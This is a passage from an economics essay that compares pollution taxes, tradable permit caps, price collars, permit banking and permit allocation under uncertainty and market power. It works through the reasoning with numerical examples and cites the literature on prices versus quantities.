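A tax also requires no new market. Under either policy, the regulator must measure what each firm uses, which is often the hardest part. A cap also needs a register of permits, a way to issue them and some protection against traders who try to corner the supply. Trading permits between countries adds to the difficulty. Pizer reports that the economists Warwick McKibbin and Peter Wilcoxen feared an international permit market would distort trade and cause disruptive flows of capital. Revenue is a weaker argument for a tax, because a cap raises money too if the government auctions the permits.

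The policies differ more in how they treat a voluntary cut. In the example with demand of 100 − x, suppose some firms decide for reasons of conscience to use ten units fewer than they would be willing to pay for. Under a tax of $40, total use falls from 60 to 50. Under a cap of 60, other firms use the freed permits, so the permit price drops to $30 and total use stays at 60. If each unit does $40 of harm, the voluntary cut prevents $400 of harm under the tax and none under the cap. Similarly, if a city pays for home insulation or a state subsidises wind farms while its power stations are under a national cap, the permits they no longer need go to other emitters.

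If a firm invents a cheap way to cut emissions and others copy it, the permit price falls, which reduces the reward for further cuts. Under a tax of $40 a unit, each further unit cut still saves the firm $40.

People who want their cuts to count under a cap can buy permits and leave them unused, and a regulator that sees the price fall may issue fewer permits next time. Offsetting also helps when a firm doubles its use or a local government subsidises coal, because the total would rise under a tax but not under a cap. Whether offsetting does more good than harm depends on whether the surprises outside the regulator's control are mostly increases or mostly cuts.

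### A tax that adjusts

Inflation weakens a tax fixed in dollars. At 3 per cent a year, a $40 tax is worth about $30 after ten years, so use in the example rises from 60 units to 70 even if nothing else changes. If the activity has also become worth $10 more per unit, in constant dollars, use reaches 80.

The law can easily correct for inflation by tying the tax rate to a price index. Growing demand is harder to handle, but a supporter of the tax will say that much of the extra use is justified, because when marginal harm is flat, the new units are worth more to firms than the damage they do. A fixed total would be the wrong aim in Pizer's later simulation with gradual damage, where the best cap rises from 13 billion tonnes in 2010 to nearly 34 billion in 2060, even as the best tax rises from about $8 to $30.

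Hoel and Karp work out how a tax should adjust if the regulator can observe the stock but not the current demand shock. At the start of each period, the regulator sets the tax equal to the discounted future harm from one more tonne, given the stock it expects at the end of the period. The tax rises linearly with the stock. With yearly revision and their higher estimate of harm, their equations imply that it rises by about three cents a tonne for each extra billion tonnes in the atmosphere. If a boom added ten billion tonnes more than expected, the tax would rise by about 30 cents. Investors could easily cope with that increase, but it would do almost nothing to bring emissions back to the original plan.

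A government that has promised a particular emissions total needs a stronger rule. It might raise the tax by 2 per cent a year above inflation while cumulative emissions stay below a published path, and by 10 per cent whenever they exceed it. Firms would know the rule in advance, but they would have to forecast total emissions to predict their future tax. This brings back part of the uncertainty that a tax was supposed to remove, and the tax acts more like a cap the more strictly the rule enforces the path.

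A cap does not guarantee a fixed total either. Pizer expects that governments would relax a climate target they had agreed to if meeting it became extremely expensive. Firms that foresee this have a reason to make their costs look high.

### Thresholds and the pace of revision

A regulator that relies on the accumulation argument must believe that emissions won't cross a known threshold before it can next act. Suppose emissions run at 12 billion tonnes a year for a decade instead of the planned 10. Even if all the extra 20 billion tonnes stayed in the air, marginal harm on Pizer's line would rise by little more than $2, and the regulator would have time to correct the tax. But if the plan was to stop just short of a known threshold, the same 20 billion tonnes would be disastrous. Newell and Pizer accept that an imminent threshold calls for a cap now, while a distant one may call for a tax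 first and a cap later.

The regulator must also judge how quickly it can realistically revise the tax. On Hoel and Karp's estimates, this hardly matters for carbon dioxide, because a tax is better by a wide margin even if it is revised only every 25 years. But the speed of revision can determine which policy is better for a harm that builds up faster. If b/c were 0.01 and the interest and decay rates were the same, a regulator that can reset its rate every year should choose a tax, while one that needs ten years to get a new rate through the legislature should choose a cap.

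## The case for a cap with tradable permits

The Weitzman rule favours a cap when each extra unit of use does much more harm than the one before. Two other arguments for a cap don't depend on harm rising this steeply. The first applies when the events that raise demand also raise the harm from each unit, which Karp and Traeger believe is true of carbon dioxide. The second is that a permit market produces a price every trading day, which the regulator can use to work out how far demand has moved.

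### Thresholds

The rescue operation in Weitzman's 1974 article is an extreme case of steepness. The value of another flight drops from enormous to nothing at a single point, because one flight too few means disaster and any extra flight is useless. Weitzman expected something similar at the level of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. He also mentioned factories that rely on a specialised ball bearing. A shortage idles machines and materials all along the production line, so the loss far exceeds the value of the missing bearings, whereas surplus bearings simply go unused.

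Suppose the firms in the running example discharge waste into a river where people swim. The river absorbs the first 60 units harmlessly, but the sixty-first makes it unfit for swimming, a loss greater than anything firms could gain from further use. The right amount is then 60 whether demand is $10 higher or $10 lower than expected. A cap of 60 achieves this every year, while a tax of $40 lets use reach 70 in a good year, which makes the river unfit for swimming. A tax of $50 would prevent that, but in a bad year it would cut use to 40, and firms would give up 20 harmless units worth $800 to them. So a tax can protect the river if the regulator knows how high demand might go, but firms give up harmless units whenever demand is lower than that.

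The argument also depends on knowing where the threshold is. Suppose the regulator knows only that it lies between 40 and 100 units, with every point equally likely, and that crossing it would do $2,400 of harm. Each extra unit in that range has a one-in-sixty chance of being the one that ruins the river, so its expected harm is $40. Expected marginal harm is therefore flat, and a $40 tax is the best policy on average, even though the actual harm comes all at once. A regulator that cares more about the worst case than the average, like those in Hill's and Kang's models, might still prefer a cap.

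Gordon (2023) similarly argues in *Carbon Taxes* that, because nobody knows how strongly emissions will respond to a given tax, a quantity target gives more assurance that warming will stay below two degrees. But, as in Pizer's simulations, a cap on emissions cannot guarantee a limit on warming.

A tax can also fail because demand is flat. Weitzman pointed out that an industry may have only a few techniques to choose from. Suppose a new filter lets firms do without their last 30 units at a cost of $40 per unit. If the tax is $39, no firm buys the filter, and if it is $41, they all do. A regulator that wants to remove only 15 units cannot do so with a tax, but it can issue 15 fewer permits.

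### When demand and harm rise together

Uncertainty about harm drops out of Weitzman's formula only if it is unrelated to uncertainty about demand. He gave the correction for related shocks in a footnote, but for two decades environmental economists generally treated uncertainty about harm as irrelevant to the choice. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, argued that this could lead to the wrong policy. With the correction, the advantage of the tax is

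**Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c² − cov / c,**

where *cov* is the covariance of the two shocks, which here is the average of their product. It is positive if harm tends to be higher than expected when demand is.

Karp and Traeger describe one of his examples, ozone that forms near the ground in polluted air. Strong sunlight produces more of it, so keeping ozone down costs more on a sunny day. People also spend more time outdoors in good weather, so the ozone does more damage to their lungs.

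When marginal harm rises gently (b = 0.25), the tax in the running example is $37.50 a year better than the cap. That changes if the harm from each unit moves by $5 in the same direction whenever demand moves by $10. The product of the two shocks is then 50 in both good and bad years, so the covariance is 50 and Δ falls to 37.50 − 50 = −$12.50, which means the cap is better.

Calculating the loss triangles gives the same answer. In a good year, demand is 110 − x and marginal harm is 45 + 0.25(x − 60), so the right amount is 64 units instead of 68. At the cap of 60, another unit is worth $50 and does $45 of harm, so the loss is ½ × 5 × 4 = $10. Under the tax, firms still use 70 units. The last one is worth $40 and does $47.50 of harm, so the loss is ½ × 7.50 × 6 = $22.50. In a bad year the right amount is 56, and each policy's loss is the same as in a good year.

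The tax does worse because firms use 70 units in years when each unit does $5 more harm than usual and 50 in years when each does $5 less, which adds an average of $50 of harm a year. When use is always 60, these differences in harm cancel out.

How closely the shocks must be related is easier to see if φ stands for the number of dollars by which harm moves when demand moves by one dollar. The tax is then better if

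**b/c < 1 − 2φ.**

Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, writes the rule in this form. With gentle harm, the cap and the tax are equally good at φ = 0.375. If φ is at least 0.5, the cap does at least as well as the tax even when marginal harm is constant. Stranlund (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies*, similarly found that when the shocks are correlated, a tax is not always the best policy, even if marginal harm is constant.

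A negative relationship favours the tax, but Stavins thought it less likely to change the recommendation from a cap to a tax. For that to happen in the example's steep case (b = 4), the harm from each unit would have to fall by more than $15 whenever demand rose by $10.

### Inventions that last

Weitzman considered related shocks again in his 2018 paper and judged the assumption of unrelated shocks especially relevant to climate change. Karp and Traeger think this is wrong for any pollutant that accumulates, if the shocks to demand come from technology.

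Suppose someone invents a much cheaper battery. Firms will now pay less for the right to emit carbon dioxide, and since the battery will still exist in ten years, they will also emit less in the future. The planet will then be cooler than expected. If each further degree of warming does more damage than the last, a tonne emitted today will do less harm. The invention therefore lowers both demand and marginal harm, while a disappointing run of research raises both. The two curves always move together in this model, and φ measures how much marginal harm moves relative to demand. The link disappears if the pollutant disperses quickly or the shock does not last.

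Slow adoption of new technology strengthens the effect. Suppose an invention will eventually lower demand by $10 and already lowers the marginal harm of today's emissions by $2. If all firms adopt it at once, φ is 0.2, and a tax is still better if marginal harm is flat enough. If adoption is only 30 per cent complete before the next policy revision, demand falls by only $3 for now, so φ is two-thirds and the cap is better however flat marginal harm is.

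In the full model, the regulator resets its policy every period after learning what happened to technology in the last one. The tax is better if

**R < 1/β − 2μ/α.**

*R* is the slope of marginal harm divided by the slope of demand, where harm includes all discounted future damage. β is the value today of a dollar received one period later, μ measures how strongly an innovation shifts marginal harm, and α is the share of the innovation that firms adopt within the period. When α = 1, the condition is close to the simpler one above.

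Karp and Traeger apply this to climate policy that is revised every five years. In their baseline, warming is proportional to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, and two degrees of warming costs about 1 per cent of world output. They discount the future at 1.5 per cent a year. The table shows how slow adoption has to be for a cap to be better than a tax.

| Assumptions about the climate | The cap is better if firms adopt less than this share of an innovation in five years |
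|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% |
| About 50 per cent more warming from each tonne | 53% |
| No damage at one degree, 5 per cent of output at three | 80% |
| Both changes together | The cap is always better |

Karp and Traeger estimate from the relationship between emissions and patents for green technology that firms adopt about 30 per cent in five years. At that rate, the cap and the tax tie in the baseline case, and the cap does better in the other three. With a discount rate of 0.5 per cent, the cap does better in all four cases however fast firms adopt. But Karp and Traeger do not claim that a cap is always better for carbon dioxide.

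Karp and Traeger's result seriously challenges the standard argument for a carbon tax, but it depends on how later governments behave. In the model, later governments respond to cheaper technology by cutting emissions further. If a government fixed the cap for decades and kept to it, a better battery would lower the permit price but leave future emissions unchanged, so a tonne emitted today would do as much harm as before. Newell and Pizer's calculations, which strongly favour a tax, assume that the regulator fixes the whole policy path in advance. Karp and Traeger reply that no government can make its successors ignore new information. They are probably right, though successors may not respond as well as the model assumes.

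Their result also covers only shocks to technology. A recession lowers demand for a few years and then passes, so it has much less effect on future emissions. Karp and Traeger assume that the regulator deals with recessions separately by tying its policy to published economic figures, and Traeger (2023), in *Cost Containment and Market Stability in Global Carbon Markets*, says that any cap should adjust to major economic swings in this way. The case for a cap without such an adjustment is therefore weaker than the table suggests. The table also doesn't show how much money is at stake, because Karp and Traeger had no good estimate of how large the technology shocks are.

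Karp has since qualified the practical conclusion. In *The gains from international carbon trade* (2025), he finds that governments' climate targets are weaker than they should be, which favours caps. But the climate policies under discussion do not let countries trade permits with each other, which favours taxes, and he finds that this second effect is larger. Separate national caps have the same drawback as fixed quotas for individual firms.

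### What the permit price reveals

When permits trade at $50 instead of the $40 that the regulator expected, the regulator can infer that demand is $10 higher than it thought. Asking firms would have been less reliable, because they might exaggerate in the hope of a looser cap without paying anything, whereas a firm that bids $50 for a permit may have to pay it. Weitzman noted that firms have a reason to distort information while the regulator is still planning, but cannot really hide the facts once the policy is in force.

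Under a tax, the regulator can work out the same thing from how much firms use. In Karp and Traeger's model, the regulator learns equally well under either policy, in time for the next revision.

However, traders quote the permit price throughout the year, whereas nobody knows total emissions until firms have measured and reported them. *Smart Cap* (Karp and Traeger, 2025) therefore proposes that each permit cover more emissions when its price is higher, according to a formula that the regulator publishes in advance. Total emissions then respond to demand during the year without further decisions by officials.

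Early information is useful only if the rules allow a quick response. A regulator that may issue extra permits during the year can react in March to a price of $50, while firms still have most of the year's decisions to make. If changing the cap requires an act of parliament, the emissions figures will probably arrive before the cap changes, so the permit price loses its advantage over them. The information will then help only if the shock lasts until the next revision, as the effect of a new technology would but that of a cold winter would not.

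The permit price can also change for reasons other than demand. Taschini (2024) separates the demand shocks behind permit prices, such as the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, from supply shocks. If traders expect the government to issue fewer permits next year, and firms can save this year's, the price rises now. A regulator that mistook this for a boom and issued more permits would undo its own policy.

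When a market has few buyers, each also has a reason to bid less than its permits are worth, to keep the price down. Under the bidding formula in Karp's paper on market concentration, five identical firms competing for the example's 60 permits would pay $20 per permit instead of $40. But if permits become worth $10 more to all five firms, the price still rises by $10, so the regulator can learn about changes in demand even when the price understates what permits are worth.

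### Price swings, lobbying and outdated totals

Under a fixed cap, every change in demand affects the permit price. In *Smart Cap*, Karp and Traeger write that price swings have plagued most permit markets, leading firms to pass up cheap cuts when the price is low and forcing them to make much more expensive ones when it is high. This is wasteful if harm accumulates slowly, but Weitzman's formula already includes the waste, so critics of caps should not count it twice. They can fairly add costs the formula omits, such as the cost to firms of guessing the next price wrongly.

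Some of the price movement may also be desirable. In the example with related shocks, the right price in a good year is $46, because the sixty-fourth unit does $46 of harm. The cap makes the price $4 too high, and the tax makes it $6 too low.

Lobbying is a problem for both policies. Firms that need permits will press for a looser cap, since raising it from 60 to 70 in the original example would cut the price from $40 to $30. Firms also press for lower tax rates and exemptions. Weitzman thought it could matter which branch of government makes the decision. If an agency sets taxes and the legislature sets quantities, the tax is more flexible but may be more vulnerable to special interests. A permit market creates some opponents of a looser cap, because anyone who has bought permits to use later loses money when the government issues more. Gordon considers bargaining over quantities an advantage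 in negotiations between countries. Negotiators can adjust each country's target until most countries gain from joining, and can keep costs down by giving countries credit for cuts they make abroad.

A harder problem is that a cap may stay in place long after it has stopped making sense. Suppose demand rises by $10 a year for five years while the cap stays at 60. If marginal harm rises gently and independently of demand, the losses add up to $2,200, compared with $137.50 under an unchanged tax of $40. If it rises steeply, the losses are $550 under the cap and $8,800 under the tax. If there is a known threshold at 60, the cap remains right however much demand grows, as long as firms would gain less from crossing the threshold than everyone else would lose. The objection that a cap is wasteful is therefore strong when marginal harm rises gently, but when it rises steeply, an outdated tax is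 far more dangerous than an outdated cap. Tying the cap to national income would help if demand grew because of a general boom, but not if it grew because of a new use for the activity that economic statistics didn't yet show.

The 2010 essay *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change* rejects the choice between a fixed tax and a fixed cap. If marginal harm rises with emissions, the price of emitting should rise too. A government can achieve this with a tax rate that increases with emissions, or by adjusting the supply of permits to produce the same price. If marginal harm rose steeply, so should the price, and a fixed cap would be right only if harm jumped at a known level of emissions. But under such a tax, firms would have to forecast total emissions to predict the tax rate, whereas with permits they can see the price when they buy.

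## The case for combining the two

A regulator can also issue a fixed number of permits, charge firms a fee for each unit they use beyond their permits, and pay firms for unused permits they hand back. Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed this scheme in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, two years after Weitzman's article. No firm will pay more for a permit than the fee, since it could pay the fee instead, and no firm will sell one for less than the payment. Oxera's consultancy report *Analysis of the Interactions and Combinations of Tax and Permit Trading Instruments* (2003) describes the hybrid as a tax ceiling on the permit price, possibly with a subsidy floor under it. A ceiling and floor together form a price collar.

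The fee for each unit not covered by a permit must be at least as high as the payment for each returned permit. If firms could return permits for $45 and pay a $40 fee for each unit those permits would have covered, they would return every permit and make $5 on each.

### Why the best combination cannot do worse

Suppose the regulator in the running example issues 60 permits. If it sets a prohibitive fee on units beyond the permits and pays nothing for unused permits, the scheme is an ordinary cap. If it sets both the fee and the payment at $40, permits can only trade at $40, and firms behave as they would under a $40 tax. In a good year they pay the fee on ten extra units, and in a bad year they return ten permits.

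Since the tax and the cap are both settings of the same scheme, a regulator that chooses the best setting can't do worse than either. Weitzman accepts this in a footnote to his 2018 paper and credits Roberts and Spence with the insight.

In the example, the best ceiling and floor do a good deal better. With gentle harm (b = 0.25), the right amount of use is 68 units in a good year, when the last unit does $42 of harm, and 52 units in a bad year, when it does $38. The regulator therefore sets the ceiling at $42 and the floor at $38. In a good year, the 60 permits alone would trade at $50, so firms pay the fee on further units until 110 − x = 42, at 68 units. In a bad year, the price would fall to $30, so firms return permits until 90 − x = 38, at 52 units. Steep harm (b = 4) works the same way, with a higher ceiling and a lower floor.

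| | Gentle harm (b = 0.25) | Steep harm (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling and floor | $42 and $38 | $48 and $32 |
| Use when demand is $10 higher | 68 | 62 |
| Use when demand is $10 lower | 52 | 58 |
| Average loss under the collar | $0 | $0 |
| Average loss under a tax of $40 | $2.50 | $160 |
| Average loss under a cap of 60 | $40 | $10 |

The Weitzman rule still applies to the width of the collar. The collar should be narrow, making it nearly a tax, when marginal harm rises slowly, and wide, making it nearly a cap, when marginal harm rises steeply.

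A collar can also account for harm that moves with demand. In the earlier case where each unit does $5 more harm in good years and $5 less in bad ones, the right amount is 64 units in good years and 56 in bad ones. A price ceiling of $46 and a floor of $34 produce those amounts.

### When demand can take any value

The collar is perfect here only because demand has two possible values and the regulator has two limits to set. Suppose instead that every shock from −$10 to +$10 is equally likely. With gentle harm and a shock of $5, the right amount is 64 units at $41, but the $42 ceiling gives 63.

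| Average loss | Gentle harm | Steep harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of $40 | $0.83 | $53.33 |
| Cap of 60 | $13.33 | $3.33 |
| Collar from the two-value case | $0.53 | $2.13 |
| Best collar around a cap of 60 | $0.16 | $1.48 |

Because large shocks are now less common, the best collars are narrower than before. They run from about $38.89 to $41.11 with gentle harm and from about $33.33 to $46.67 with steep harm. They remove over half of the loss under the better pure policy, but not all of it.

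More steps bring the policy closer to the ideal. When marginal harm rises gently, the regulator could offer four extra permits at $41 and any number beyond that at $42. Use would then be exactly right for shocks of $5 and $10 and nearly right for shocks in between. With very many small steps, the price at which the regulator releases each permit follows the marginal harm curve.

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, describe a way to combine permits and taxes. Each unit requires a permit, which carries a usage fee equal to the harm that unit does. When harm rises steeply, permit 58 has a fee of $32, permit 60 a fee of $40 and permit 62 a fee of $48. The regulator issues more permits than firms could ever want. In a good year, firms use 62. Permit 62 sells for nothing because its fee equals what the unit is worth to firms, while permit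 58 sells for $16. Every unit therefore costs firms $48, including the fee and the price of the permit, and the regulator doesn't have to guess demand.

### A tax that rises with use

The same result is possible without permits. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a tax does worse than a cap in Weitzman's formula only because he holds the tax rate fixed while marginal harm rises. If the rate instead follows marginal harm, a single polluting firm will emit the right amount whatever its demand turns out to be. A cap is a crude version of such a schedule, with no charge up to the limit and a prohibitive one above it. Weitzman wanted simple policies, but Kaplow and Shavell reply that people already look up their income tax in a table.

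The schedule also requires less information. The regulator needs only the harm curve to set it, whereas finding the best fixed tax or the best cap also requires the probabilities of different demand curves. Kaplow and Shavell prove that a regulator that doesn't know the harm curve should use expected harm at each level, as long as harm and demand are unrelated.

A regulator can also use expected harm to set a collar. If it thinks the gentle and steep harm curves are equally likely, expected marginal harm rises by $2.125 a unit, which puts the right collar at roughly $33 to $47. Averaged over the two curves, this collar loses about $9, compared with $25 for the cap and $81.25 for the tax. A regulator has the most to gain from a combination when it can't tell whether the Weitzman rule favors a cap or a tax.

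When many firms share one harm curve, the rate must depend on their combined use, so each firm again has to forecast the total. Kaplow and Shavell expect firms to learn to do this well within a few periods, just as they learn to predict next week's price for their materials. Alternatively, the regulator can announce each period's rate in advance, based on use in the previous period. Kaplow and Shavell think the announced rate would soon be close to the right one.

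If harm rises gently, a regulator can plausibly find the right tax rate by repeatedly setting it at last period's marginal harm. Suppose demand stays $10 higher than expected. With gentle harm, use goes from 70 units to 67.5 and then to about 68.1, approaching the right level of 68. With steep harm, the same rule causes wide swings. Marginal harm at 70 units is $80, and at that rate firms use only 30. Marginal harm is zero at 30 units, so the rate drops to zero and use jumps to 110. The regulator can prevent these swings by moving the rate only part of the way each time, and moving it a fifth of the way would give the right rate of $48 at once. But to choose that fraction, the regulator has to know the slope of demand, and the schedule was supposed to make that sort of information unnecessary.

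The problem hardly arises for carbon dioxide, because the regulator can set each year's rate from a published schedule based on the previous year's stock, as *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change* proposes.

When harm depends on a single year's use and rises steeply, the regulator can do better by asking firms for their demand first. In a mechanism that Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote, each firm reports how much it would use at every possible rate. The regulator adds up the reports, finds the rate at which total use matches the harm curve, and sends each firm its allowance and its bill. With many firms this works almost perfectly, because no firm can shift the rate much by lying. An auction that offers more permits at higher prices would have much the same effect.

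If the rate each firm paid rose with its own use, the firm would not have to guess, but a large firm would face a higher rate than a small one and would make expensive cuts while the small firm passed up cheap ones. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, weigh this waste against the benefit of a rising charge. They find that the best schedule is steeper when the regulator is less certain of total abatement costs, and flatter when firms differ more in ways the regulator can observe. They also note that regulators rarely use the ingenious schemes theorists have proposed for this problem.

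### Saving permits and using them early

Letting firms bank and borrow permits makes a cap flexible without price limits. This approach rests on the assumption that a unit does similar harm whenever firms use it, which may not be true of training compute if algorithms keep improving.

Weitzman's 2018 paper tests how much this flexibility is worth. The regulator issues permits for two periods at once, 120 in the running example, before it knows either period's demand shock. Firms learn both shocks, s₁ and s₂, at the very start and may use the permits whenever they like. They move permits between the periods until one more unit is worth the same in each, which gives

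x₁ = 60 + (s₁ − s₂)/2c and x₂ = 60 − (s₁ − s₂)/2c.

If a good year precedes a bad one, firms use 70 units and then 50, and permits cost $40 in both years, as they would under the tax. If both years are good, firms gain nothing from moving permits between years, so they use 60 units each year and permits cost $50, as they would under a separate cap for each year. When the two shocks are independent, each pattern occurs half the time, so the average loss is halfway between the loss under the tax and the loss under separate caps.

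| Average loss over two years | Gentle harm | Steep harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of $40 | $5 | $320 |
| 120 permits, usable in either year | $42.50 | $170 |
| Cap of 60 in each year | $80 | $20 |

Flexible permits always come second. The ranking does not depend on independent shocks, because Weitzman's formulas for the gaps between the policies are

tax over flexible permits: (c − b) × E[(s₁ + s₂)²] / 4c²

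flexible permits over separate caps: (c − b) × E[(s₁ − s₂)²] / 4c²,

where E stands for the average over all possible shocks. The squares can't be negative, so if harm is flatter than demand the tax comes first and the separate caps last, and if harm is steeper the order reverses. (If b = c, all three tie.) Weitzman found the result surprising, since his model also allows unlimited borrowing, which real permit schemes rarely do.

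He still sees uses for banking. A government that insists on a cap for carbon dioxide should allow it, and a government that doesn't know whether the harm curve or the demand curve is steeper might choose it to avoid the worst outcome. He also identifies an exception. If harm depends only on the two-period total, the timing of firms' permit use doesn't affect anyone else. Flexible permits then always beat separate caps for each period, and they also beat the tax if the harm curve is steeper than the demand curve. So if a total must stay below a known threshold, the cap should let firms choose when to use their permits.

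In *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (2019), Pizer and Brian Prest reach a very different conclusion. They let firms carry permits across a revision of the policy, so a permit's value today depends on what firms expect the regulator to do next. If the regulator always chooses the best policy and firms predict it correctly, permits can produce the ideal outcome in every period, which a tax can't do because nothing links this year's tax to next year's.

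Suppose, for example, that marginal harm rises slowly with use and that firms will value each unit at $10 more than expected for two years. The regulator has issued 60 permits for the first year but will learn of the shock before issuing any for the second, when it will want 68 units of use at $42. Firms foresee this and refuse to pay more than $42 now. They use 68 units in the first year by borrowing eight permits, and the regulator issues 76 the next year to cover the debt and that year's use. Use is right in both years even though the first cap was too tight. A $40 tax would have led to 70 units in the first year, and the regulator could have corrected the tax only for the second.

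The two models therefore differ in what happens to permits when the policy changes. In Weitzman's, permits are valid only until the next revision, so the regulator's later knowledge has no effect on what firms pay now. In Pizer and Prest's, permits remain valid after the revision, so their price today reflects the expected correction. Weitzman, who saw an earlier version of their paper, called this a "forceful assumption" about how rational people are.

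Banking permits across revisions demands a lot of governments and firms. If firms wrongly expect a new government to issue enough permits to push the price down to $30, they will use 80 units in the first year instead of 68. When marginal harm rises gently, that mistake costs $90, whereas a fixed tax would have lost $2.50. Pizer and Prest find that taxes regain the advantage when governments set policy badly or firms misjudge what governments will do. The case for banking across revisions is therefore strong for an agency that follows a published rule, such as Kaplow and Shavell's rule of issuing more permits whenever the price exceeds marginal harm, but weak where an election will decide the next cap.

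### An uncertain total

Hsu reports that some environmental organisations prefer caps because they care more about a definite cut each year than about the lowest cost. A collar doesn't guarantee that cut. The collars in the example still average 60 units across good and bad years, since firms return as many permits in bad years as they add in good ones, but this holds only if demand falls short of the forecast as often as it exceeds it.

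If demand keeps growing, the price reaches the ceiling and stays there, so the collar becomes a tax. Suppose again that demand rises by $10 a year for five years and nobody revises the policy. The table gives total losses under the $38–$42 and $32–$48 collars.

| Policy left unchanged for five years | Gentle harm | Steep harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of $40 | $137.50 | $8,800 |
| Cap of 60 | $2,200 | $550 |
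| Collar with unlimited extra units at the ceiling | $75 | $4,800 |
| Collar with extra units limited to 8 (gentle) or 2 (steep) | $1,200 | $300 |

When harm rises fast, the unlimited collar does almost nine times as much damage as the plain cap. The proof that a combination can do no worse covers only the best combination for the shocks that can actually occur, and this regulator had planned for shocks of $10. A limited reserve of extra permits protects against this error. Murray, Newell and Pizer proposed such a reserve for carbon markets, to balance certainty about cost against certainty about emissions. But the same limit is expensive when harm rises slowly, so the Weitzman rule also applies to the price ceiling. A regulator should sell unlimited permits at the ceiling price if harm rises slowly, limit the number if harm rises fast, and sell no extra permits at any price if the sixty-first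 unit would ruin the river.

### Lobbyists and speculators

A collar gives lobbyists three numbers to fight over instead of one. If industry gets the ceiling lowered to $35, below the price the regulator expected, the scheme becomes a $35 tax in every ordinary year, whatever total the law sets. But a collar may also make agreement easier, because it protects each side from what it fears most, firms from a price of $50 and environmental groups from a price of $30. *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change* adds that a schedule agreed at the outset needs no further political decisions. Politicians still have to leave it alone, though, which will be hardest when the price has been at the ceiling for a year and firms want it lower.

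Traders can also bet that the regulator will fail to hold its price limits, much as currency traders bet against a central bank that defends an exchange rate. Suppose the regulator has eight reserve permits to sell at $42, and traders expect a price of $50 next year. If they can save permits, they will buy all eight at once, and the reserve will be gone before any firm needs it. At the lower limit, buying back permits at $38 costs money, and if traders suspect that the treasury will stop paying, they will rush to sell theirs back before it does.

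How serious this is depends on the details of the scheme. Firms pay Roberts and Spence's fee only on units they use, so speculators have nothing to hoard, and a regulator that prefers to sell extra permits can make them expire at the end of the year. The floor needs no public money if the regulator auctions its permits and refuses to sell below $38, but this works only while firms still need to buy at auction. If they have saved enough permits from earlier years, they can trade those among themselves for less, and the price will stay below the floor until they have used most of the surplus.

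## Does it matter who gets the permits first

In every permit scheme, the regulator must decide who gets the permits first. It can auction them, give them to existing firms or give them to citizens, who would then sell them to firms. In the standard theory, this decision determines who gets the money but not who ends up using the permits. Hahn and Stavins call this the independence property in *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal to politicians*. A market has this property if trading meets the cap at the lowest cost and the final use of permits does not depend on who received them first.

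The idea goes back to Coase's 1960 article. Suppose a rancher's cattle trample a neighbour's crops. If one more steer earns the rancher $50 and destroys $30 of crops, the rancher will keep it whether or not the law makes him pay for the damage. If he is liable, he pays the $30 and still gains $20. If he isn't, the farmer would offer at most $30 to be rid of the steer, which is less than it earns the rancher. Coase assumed that bargaining costs nothing, but stressed that in practice it often costs a lot. Montgomery's 1972 proof extended the idea to permit markets.

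### Why a free permit is not free to use

Suppose permits trade at $40 and a cannery has received ten of them free. If it uses one for a unit worth $30 to it, it ends up $10 poorer than if it had sold the permit, so it sells. A cannery with no permits would also go without that unit, because it would have to buy a permit for $40. Both canneries use exactly the units worth more than $40 to them, and the only difference is that the first is $400 richer.

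This is politically convenient because the government can set the cap and let legislators give permits to whichever interests they need to win over, without changing total emissions or the total cost of the policy (Hahn and Stavins 2012, *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*). With other kinds of legislation, winning support through such favors usually makes the policy worse.

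The argument holds only if firms can't influence the permit price, can trade cheaply, keep their free permits whatever they do, and try to minimise their costs. If any of these conditions fails, the first allocation can affect who uses the permits. As long as the regulator enforces the cap, total use stays the same, so there is no extra harm, but some permits may be used by firms that gain less from them than others would.

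### A firm that can move the price

Hahn (1982), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, analysed a market in which one firm is large enough to influence the permit price. Suppose the firms in the running example are split into two sides, each with demand of 100 − 2x, so that their combined demand is still 100 − x. One side is a single large firm, and the other consists of many small firms that take the price as given. With a cap of 60, the best split is 30 units for each side, at a price of $40.

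Suppose the large firm starts with all 60 permits. It could sell 30 of them at $40, but it does better by selling only 20 at $60. To sell one more, it would have to lower the price to $58 for every buyer, so the extra sale would bring in only $18, while keeping that permit for its own use is worth $21.

If it starts with no permits, it has the opposite reason to trade too little. It buys 20 at $20 each. A twenty-first would be worth $59 to it, but buying one more would raise the price of all 21 to $22 and add $62 to its bill.

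In both cases, ten units go to the side of the market that values them less. The first is worth $40 more to the other side, and the gap falls steadily to zero at the efficient split, so the loss is ½ × 10 × 40 = $200. More generally, if the large firm starts with *a* permits, it uses 20 + a/3 units.

| Permits the large firm starts with | Units it uses | Units the small firms use | Permit price | Value lost |
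|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | $20 | $200 |
| 15 | 25 | 35 | $30 | $50 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | $40 | $0 |
| 45 | 35 | 25 | $50 | $50 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | $60 | $200 |

The regulator can avoid the loss by giving the large firm exactly as many permits as it would use in a competitive market, so that it has no reason to trade. The regulator would need to know the firm's demand to get this right, but the loss from a small mistake is small. If the firm's demand is $10 higher than the regulator thought and the firm starts with 30 permits, the loss is about $1.40. Even the worst cases in the table waste less than 5 per cent of the $4,200 that 60 units are worth to firms. The loss could be a larger share in a market with only a few big buyers, as a market in compute permits might be.

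An auction does not solve this problem. If every winning bidder pays the same price, the large firm is in the same position as if it had started with no permits. It bids for only 20 permits, the price is $20, and the treasury collects $1,200 instead of $2,400. In Karp's example, five identical firms also bid too low, but they all held back equally, so the permits were still evenly divided.

### The cost of trading, and firms that don't trade when they should

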